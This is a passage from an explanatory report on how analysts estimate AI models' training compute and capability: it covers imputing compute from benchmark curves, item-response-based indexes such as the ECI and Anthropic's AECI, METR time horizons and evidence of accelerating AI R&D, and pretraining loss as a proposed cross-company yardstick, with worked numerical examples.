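If the reference models for Model X were six months old, correcting at a sixfold annual rate would lower its estimate from 2.3 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. The ends of Ho's range would give 1.6 × 10^25 or 3.2 × 10^24. An analyst should certainly make some correction, but even with a curve only six months old, its size can determine whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold.

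### Which rate, and at what scale?

The right rate also depends on the kind of model. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated how quickly the compute that later developers need to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year and a weighted average rate of about 60-fold.

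These rates are noisy, ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year across individual score levels, which one commenter took as a sign of an unreliable method. Only the model trained with the least compute at each level affects the line, so one figure that is too low can distort it. In an early version, wrong compute figures for two models helped push the result to about 200-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200. Still, it makes sense that catching up is faster than advancing the frontier, since followers can learn from the leader's methods and train on its outputs. If so, a curve would overstate the compute of a follower trained with little compute by more than that of a new record-holder.

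Developers also differ in how much compute they need to reach similar performance at any one time. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. A curve relating scores to compute, drawn through Grok 4, would therefore have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of about five, despite being only a month old. A month of general progress can't plausibly explain this gap, because a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year.

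The sixfold estimate assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found otherwise when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Most later refinements they tested, though, gave about the same benefit at every size.

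If gains grow with scale, a correction based on the largest models would be too big for small ones. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, whereas an earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. But the evidence for very large models is limited. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments below 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated as far as 10^23. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether the rate changes with scale, but had too little data.

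Choosing better reference models can reduce the bias. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That leaves fewer points on the curve, and the most efficient developers rarely publish their compute, so the best reference models are often missing.

Another option is to fit a curve to the best scores at each level of compute instead of the typical ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids of this kind and found that curves from earlier generations of models mostly held for later ones. Inverting such a curve would give roughly the least compute that could have produced a score. That is useful as a lower limit, but it would underestimate the compute used by any developer with ordinary methods.

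### Reasoning, distillation and training for the test

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. A curve fitted to models from that time mostly describes the effect of pretraining, so it can greatly overestimate the training compute of reasoning models. If each tenfold increase in compute added 12 points on GPQA Diamond, o1-high's 29-point lead over GPT-4o would imply about 260 times GPT-4o's compute, but the extra training probably added less than a tenth.

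On the index Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. An analyst could therefore infer two different amounts of training compute for the same model. Using the lower score for comparison with older models removes part of the problem, but reasoning models that can't be run with reasoning turned off have no such score.

Distillation has a similar effect. Imputing DistilBERT's compute from its benchmark scores would give a figure close to its teacher's, which is roughly 30 times too high. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, but admit that developers often don't say which models are distilled.

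Two models from Alibaba show how these effects can add up. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. Its reasoning version beat the older model with, by Scher's calculation, a tenth of the compute. Anyone who used the older model as a reference would overestimate the newer one's compute at least tenfold. The two models were also very close in capability before post-training, so reasoning wasn't the only cause.

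Developers can also train for the benchmarks by choosing data that resembles the questions. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, and publishing a score doesn't prove that a developer trained for it. But at 0.168 units per unit of log compute, a difference of 0.12 would double the imputed training compute, even though it may be too small to matter much in a ranking of models.

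The choice of benchmarks affects compute estimates differently for different companies. Claude models did better than their overall capability would predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An analyst who relied on coding tests would therefore tend to overestimate Claude's compute relative to Gemini's. But newer methods, reasoning, distillation and training for tests generally all push estimates upwards, which fits Anthropic's statement that public estimates for its Claude models were typically too high.

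### Why imputed figures can't show how compute affects scores

A small example shows why Epoch AI wants imputed figures left out of studies of compute and benchmark scores. Suppose a researcher has measured compute for twenty models, and their scores on a benchmark differ from the fitted curve by 6 points on average. The researcher then adds twenty models whose compute is imputed from that curve. These models lie exactly on the curve, so the average error falls to 3 points, and compute seems to predict scores twice as well even though the researcher has learned nothing new about compute. Imputing from several benchmarks would make the problem slightly harder to see, because the added models would no longer lie exactly on any one curve.

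Studies of algorithmic progress would be wrong in a different way, because they would miss efficiency gains. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score. The true efficiency gain is sixfold. But if the developer keeps its compute secret and an analyst imputes it from last year's curve relating compute to scores, the database will record 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who compares that figure with the curve will wrongly conclude that methods haven't improved.

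Correcting the figure first doesn't solve this. An analyst who assumes a sixfold gain would divide by six and record 10^25 FLOP, and the researcher would then find a sixfold gain, even if the developer had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the true gain were threefold.

Epoch AI's database has a field for the method behind each compute figure, so researchers can filter out the imputed ones. Researchers are more likely to mistake an imputed figure for a measurement when someone has copied it into a chart or news story without that label.

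## How is capability estimated for models that have been tested little or not at all?

Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues built the single capability score behind the ECI from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Even after they dropped every model with three or fewer results, only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth, had a result.

If a model has scores on a few tests, analysts can use them to estimate its capability and predict its scores on other tests. If it has no scores, they have to estimate its capability from its training compute, its release date or the developer's earlier models.

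### One scale for models and tests

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have taken different exams. A pupil who scores 60 per cent on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80 per cent on an easy exam, so examiners estimate the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. They can do this as long as enough pupils have answered questions from both exams.

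Ho and colleagues treat AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. Their formula is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, α is high, and scores climb from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent over a small range of capability. Mixing easy tasks with very hard ones lowers α, so scores climb more slowly as capability increases.

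This is the same S-shaped curve that analysts use to impute compute from scores, with capability in place of compute. The formula doesn't include compute or dates, so researchers can later test how the capability scores relate to both without having assumed a relationship.

To fit the formula, a program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, which takes a few seconds. The data alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The ECI uses the same method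 with a different zero and a different unit, which gives scores like 140 or 150.

### Predicting a test from two others

Suppose Model Y has taken a science test and a mathematics test but not a programming test. Other models have taken all three, so an analyst already has the difficulties and slopes. All the numbers here are invented:

| Test | Difficulty (D) | Slope (α) | Model Y's score | Implied capability |
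|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.8 | 2.0 | 80% | 2.49 |
| Mathematics | 2.6 | 1.5 | 40% | 2.33 |
| Programming | 3.0 | 1.2 | not taken | |

The last column comes from turning the formula round:

C = D + (1 ÷ α) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

For science, this gives 1.8 + ln(4) ÷ 2 = 2.49. The two tests give slightly different values, and about 2.4 fits both best. Putting that into the formula for the programming test gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.72)), or 33 per cent.

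Epoch AI publishes such curves for the ECI, so readers can convert an index score into expected results on particular benchmarks. Results differ widely between benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and for those with more than 40 it explained 81 per cent. Ho and colleagues compared the predictions with scores they had used to fit the formula, so predictions of missing scores would probably be somewhat less accurate.

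### How uncertain is the score?

Model Y's predicted score of 33 per cent is less certain than it looks. If each test score is typically off by 5 points, the capability estimate has a 90 per cent range of about 2.24 to 2.57, and the programming prediction runs from 29 to 37 per cent. That range assumes the analyst knows exactly how hard the programming test is. If the difficulty of 3.0 has a standard error of 0.3, the range widens to 21 to 47 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the difficulty estimate, so running Model Y on more science questions would barely narrow the range.

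This problem is worst for new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first and most results fall on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, which would make its predictions for the next generation of models on those tests too low.

In the original paper, Ho and colleagues set the end of each error bar by moving that model's capability away from its best-fit value until the total error of the fit rose by 5 per cent. A long bar means the data constrain the value only weakly, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies inside it.

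Epoch AI made the index Bayesian in its November 2026 revision. A Bayesian fit starts from a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and gives more weight to the combinations that match the results better. Each model gets a distribution of possible capabilities instead of a single best value. A prediction made from all the combinations includes uncertainty about the test's difficulty. An analyst working from a single best fit would have to add that uncertainty by hand, as in the example of Model Y. When a model has few results, its distribution stays wide and depends more on the starting assumptions.

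The distribution doesn't have to be symmetrical either. A model that gets nearly everything right could be slightly or far better than the tests require, so its range should extend further upwards. Some of Epoch AI's older intervals had this shape. For example, it put Gemini 3 Pro, a leading Google model of November 2025, at 154.0, with an interval from 2.4 points below that to 4.4 points above it.

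A Bayesian interval is only as reliable as the formula it is based on. It covers uncertainty about where a model sits on the capability scale, but not about whether a single scale is enough.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's method is usually called AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that AECI can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. Anthropic can therefore place a new model on the scale before anyone has run all of them. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says the dataset covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

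The tests differ in content as well as number. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference but guesses that AECI has more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. If so, progress in mathematics has more influence on the ECI among the strongest models.

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 an ECI of 142.7 (90 per cent interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o3 an ECI of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The intervals don't overlap, so o3 is clearly ahead on Epoch AI's tests, and it would probably be ahead on Anthropic's too. The 4.4-point gap can't be carried over to Anthropic's index, because each index has its own zero and unit.

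Two shared models are too few to set a reliable conversion rate between ECI and AECI. Suppose, for illustration, that AECI put o1 at 120 and o3 at 126. Their ECI scores differ by 4.4 points, so one ECI point would equal 6 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.4 AECI points. But if the errors in the two ECI scores are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.7 points, and the conversion rate anywhere from 0.9 to 2.5. Using many shared models would reduce that error, but the two indexes would still measure different mixtures of skills. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding would score lower on AECI than any such conversion predicts.

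Relative changes in growth rates are easier to compare. If an index's growth rate doubles from 5 points a year to 10, it still doubles after someone multiplies every score by 1.4 and adds 20. A statement that progress has sped up by some factor therefore means much the same thing on either index, although the factors may differ because the indexes use different tests.

### Estimates without any test

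To estimate the capability of a model with no results, an analyst can start from the developer's previous model and add the expected gains from extra compute and from better methods. Using the central figures from Ho and colleagues, the calculation is:

new capability = old capability + 0.168 × ln(compute ratio) + 0.297 × years

Suppose Model Y's developer trains a successor nine months later with three times the compute. The extra compute adds 0.168 × 1.10 = 0.18 and the nine months add 0.22, so the estimate rises from 2.40 to about 2.81. The expected score on the invented programming test would rise from 33 to 44 per cent.

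The two coefficients are as uncertain as the efficiency estimates that came from the same three families of Llama models. But the forecast for the successor is between 2.81 and 2.83 whichever family's coefficients are used. All three sets of coefficients must match the same overall trend, so a lower estimate of compute's contribution comes with a higher estimate of the contribution from better methods. These two errors cancel as long as compute grows at about its usual pace.

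If the pace of compute growth changes, they no longer cancel. For a model with a hundred times the compute and no improvement in methods, the Llama 2 coefficients add 0.92 and the Llama 3.1 coefficients add 0.55. The calculation is therefore least reliable for models that depart from a trend, which are the ones a regulator or forecaster would most like to know about.

An analyst who knows only a model's release date can estimate its capability by extrapolating from the best models of the time. In the data up to late 2025, the best capability score rose by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate is not constant, and a linear extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best scores of the following year because reasoning models were then arriving. On the ECI, the best score has risen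 by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models.

A release date is also a poor guide to the capability of any model that was not meant to set a record. Starting from o3's score in April 2025, a rise of 14 points a year gives an ECI of about 151 by 7 August. GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model released that day, scored 138.8, which is below even o1 and roughly 11 months' progress below the trend. An analyst who uses the date needs to know at least whether the developer was aiming for the frontier.

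Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's benchmark scores from its release date in two steps. It first uses the date to predict the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and the results determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. It then uses that rating to predict the benchmark scores. The benchmarks cover software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and all depend heavily on a model's ability to use tools.

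Forecasters can also use a developer's earlier models to adjust predictions for particular skills, such as Claude's strength in coding. If a company's last three models each beat the prediction for a coding benchmark by 6 points, a reasonable guess for the next model is the prediction plus 6 points, unless the company has changed its priorities.

### From a score to a length of task

An index score is hard to interpret on its own. METR's time horizon instead expresses capability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The horizon is shorter when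 the required success rate is 80 per cent.

Measuring a horizon means timing people on a large number of tasks and then running the model on them. Ho and colleagues tried to predict it from the capability score. They fitted a line to a random 60 per cent of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the other 40 per cent. The score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). With the answer in minutes, the formula is:

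time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability score | Predicted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

Single benchmarks generally did worse. The median of the 18 with enough data explained 62 per cent of the variation, and GPQA Diamond explained 75 per cent. FrontierMath explained 97 per cent, but on only about ten models, where such a high figure can easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gave less accurate predictions than guessing the average, which is odd because much of METR's testing involves software.

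An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors on individual models. If horizons typically vary by a factor of four either side of the middle, predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.7. Small errors in the capability score also matter, because adding 0.2 units, about the spread among the ten best models Ho and colleagues compared, doubles the predicted horizon.

Training compute can predict the horizon only through the capability score, so the estimate includes the errors of both steps. If methods stay the same, ten times the compute should raise the score by 0.39 and make the horizon about four times as long. The horizon could grow by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5, depending on which Llama family supplies the coefficient. Most models use better methods than their predecessors, so an estimate from compute alone would be too low.

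Long forecasts are even more fragile. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the frontier to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028 and converted this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives roughly 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5, so they seem to count 168 hours in a week. With 40-hour working weeks, the same forecast would be more than a year.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of this kind greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The horizon for real work inside OpenAI, at a success rate of 80 per cent, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

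This is a good reason not to treat a predicted horizon as the length of job a company could hand to a model. It is weaker evidence against the formula, because the formula predicts a model's result on METR's tasks, which are mostly tidier than office work. To predict success at real work, an analyst would need to fit a new line to data from such work, which few companies have published so far.

### Models that only the developer can test

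Outsiders have usually had to estimate the capability of unreleased models by extrapolating from the developer's public ones. METR was able to check how well this works at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and capability growth was a central part of that question.

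METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw training and compute figures and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models had finished training between July and October. METR refers to them as Models 2, 3 and 4.

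METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about 1.9 years of progress, at the old rate, in one year, and an outsider who extended the old trend would have placed its newest models about 0.9 years of progress too low.

Even an outsider with every public score would have seen a slower rise. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models made that interpretation much harder to defend.

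METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that AECI exaggerates progress because its tasks are easy to check, or that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and made an ordinary year look fast.

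The errors could also go the other way. METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects and that some growth rates had recently risen again.

A change in the slope of an index is not strong evidence by itself. Ho and colleagues tested their own detector on artificial data. When the rate of progress really did double, the detector usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average when nothing had changed. METR's interval comfortably excludes a constant rate, and METR also had interviews and internal measurements suggesting that using AI roughly doubled the pace of progress. It gave little weight to informal staff polls, in which employees reported working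 up to 12 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration.

Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

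The 1.9 figure is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a result that others can reproduce, but it is still better than what the public had before. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

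### Can one number describe uneven skills?

A model that is very good at coding but poor at vision can get the same single score as one that is fairly good at both. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, in which two numbers captured most of the differences between scores. The first was close to Ho and colleagues' measure of general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models that rank high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, like many Claude models.

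A second number would improve predictions for models like these, but the first still provides most of the predictive power on existing benchmarks. The first number is much less useful for skills that hardly any benchmark covers. METR tried to cover some of these skills in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody could have predicted these failures from an index made up mostly of mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

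### Which tests, and how they connect

Saturated benchmarks, and those on which every model still scores zero, add almost nothing to a capability index. The index mainly depends on benchmarks where models' scores differ, and these tend to be the ones where models have recently been improving. If AI were advancing quickly in five skills and standing still in five others, the index would mostly reflect progress in the first five.

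This bias partly cancels when researchers compare two periods, because it is present in both. It doesn't cancel if developers have shifted their effort towards skills that are easy to test, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns may have happened. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the speed-up since 2024 may be smaller for other kinds of work.

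If only a few models have been tested on both the public and the internal benchmarks, one unusual model can shift all the internal tests up or down relative to the public ones. AECI has little of this overlap, which makes its comparisons between Claude and other companies' models less reliable. Comparisons between Claude models, such as METR's finding, depend on the overlap much less, provided that Anthropic ran old and new models on enough of the same tests.

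The result also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers had not changed. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results for individual questions, as examiners do, but many benchmarks publish only averages.

### Weak testing and uncertain units

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and supporting software that bring out its best performance. Much of the data behind the ECI comes from outside sources that tested different models with different software. A score predicted from such data is roughly what the model would get with average effort, and a determined user might get much better performance from it. Apollo Research therefore makes two forecasts for each benchmark, one assuming low elicitation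 and one assuming high. The high forecast is more useful for safety, because a dangerous skill still matters if it takes a skilled person to draw it out.

Finally, a point on the index may not always represent the same amount of progress. The S-shaped curve determines how far apart two models are, and a different curve could keep them in the same order while changing the spacing at the top of the scale. An apparent acceleration might then shrink or disappear. Progress on the ECI sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October. Because both measures show an acceleration, though of different sizes, the curve alone is unlikely to have created it.

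Analysts can avoid some of this by using the index to predict something a tester could observe, and reporting that prediction instead of the index. An example is "Model Y will score between 21 and 47 per cent on this programming test". This is clear whatever the units of C, and anyone who later gets access to the model can check it.

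## Can pretraining loss serve as a common yardstick?

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. AI companies have long used it to judge their own models but have rarely published it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and arguing against relying on loss alone.

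Outsiders usually can't measure the loss of a closed model, because they would need the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to each token. Loss is therefore useful as a common measure only if developers publish it or let auditors measure it.

### From probabilities to perplexity

Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

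loss = −(1 ÷ n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 10 and 80 per cent. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −0.22, which average −1.07, so the loss is 1.07 and the perplexity is e^1.07, or 2.9. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. This loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

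A program can use a model's predictions to compress text. It can store a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens take up little space. The three tokens in the example would need 1.0, 3.3 and 0.3 bits, or 4.6 in total. A model with a lower loss would fit the same text into a smaller file, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor.

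### Pachocki's case for loss

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The code is held out, meaning that OpenAI keeps it out of the training data. This makes the loss a fixed-methodology proxy, since OpenAI applies the same formula to the same text for every model. The perplexities below follow from OpenAI's log-perplexities:

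| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
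| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown, but probably also transformative |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later training mainly draws them out. If so, a measure of pretraining should give some warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. It should also stay useful longer than a benchmark. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, whereas pretraining loss was still falling in 2026.

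Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki's example of a milestone they would need to reach is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date.

The table is of limited use for predicting abilities, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact and acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand what would appear at each loss level. thezvi adds that loss and mathematical ability would be correlated even if neither caused the other, since almost everything about these models improves over time. A loss limit of 0.70 might come just before a dangerous new ability or well after it.

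### What makes two figures comparable?

Two losses are directly comparable only if they come from the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. MAI-2 divides text into tokens with the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, so this figure can be compared directly with theirs on that test set. Suleyman put the result in the same range as that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

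Most companies use different tokenizers. One that packs more text into each token gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which spreads the loss over the length of the text:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

The formula divides by ln 2 (0.693) to convert natural-log units (nats) into bits, so it works only if the loss is in nats. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, which is also the usual convention. If the figures were already in bits, dividing by ln 2 would make them 44 per cent too high.

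If OpenAI's tokens average four bytes on this code, an assumption for illustration, MAI-2's result is:

0.819 ÷ (0.693 × 4) = 0.295 bits per byte

An equally good model with three-byte tokens would have a loss of only 0.614 per token. Someone comparing the raw losses would wrongly think it was much better.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's losses, which are about a third of OpenAI's. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic's losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Anthropic measured them on its own code, so they can't be ranked against OpenAI's. A difference in units alone could also produce a gap this large. Converted from nats per token to bits per byte, at four bytes per token, the loss of 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would be 0.274, which is within Anthropic's range.

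Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in the test text or in the models' training data. A model trained on more code will tend to have a lower loss on code without necessarily being better overall. Pachocki concedes that for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained mostly on other kinds of text, loss on code is a poor measure of general ability.

Companies could share one test set, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, but a competitor that has the text could also train on it. An independent evaluator could keep the text secret and run the test at each company. Another option is to measure a few models on both companies' test sets and work out a conversion between the two. Losses on different texts usually have a fairly smooth relationship, so the conversion might be accurate enough for a rough comparison.

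### Did loss really start falling seven times faster?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which has a loss of 0.732. If the loss kept falling from there at the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

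Part of the contrast comes from an unusually slow period before 2026. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904 and o3 has a loss of 0.902, which fits that account. OpenAI was improving its products mainly through post-training, so the nearly constant loss is little evidence of how fast pretraining could have advanced. Pachocki attributes the later acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work.

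Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible. One potential cause is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change.

If, for example, the new tokens held 5 per cent more text on average, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 on the old scale. The improvement since GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. The earlier decline would be steeper, and the acceleration would shrink from sevenfold to between four- and fivefold. But the change of tokenizer can't explain the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 among later models, unless OpenAI changed it again.

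The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. If it contained a million independent tokens, and the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, the average loss would have a standard error of 0.0015. But tokens in the same file are related, and if the set held only as much independent information as 10,000 tokens, the standard error would be 0.015. Comparisons between models are more precise than that, because a difficult passage raises the loss of every model. Random error might explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but not the fall in 2026. A bigger risk is that progress on a small sample of one company's code may differ from progress on other text.

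Anthropic's curve is a partial check on OpenAI's, since it comes from different code. By the figures in 凤凰网, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.043 a year up to the November internal model, about twice as fast. The speed-up is smaller without the unreleased internal models. These data are therefore some evidence that pretraining sped up in 2026, but by far less than sevenfold. They don't establish whether OpenAI's curve is right, because the two companies need not have sped up together.

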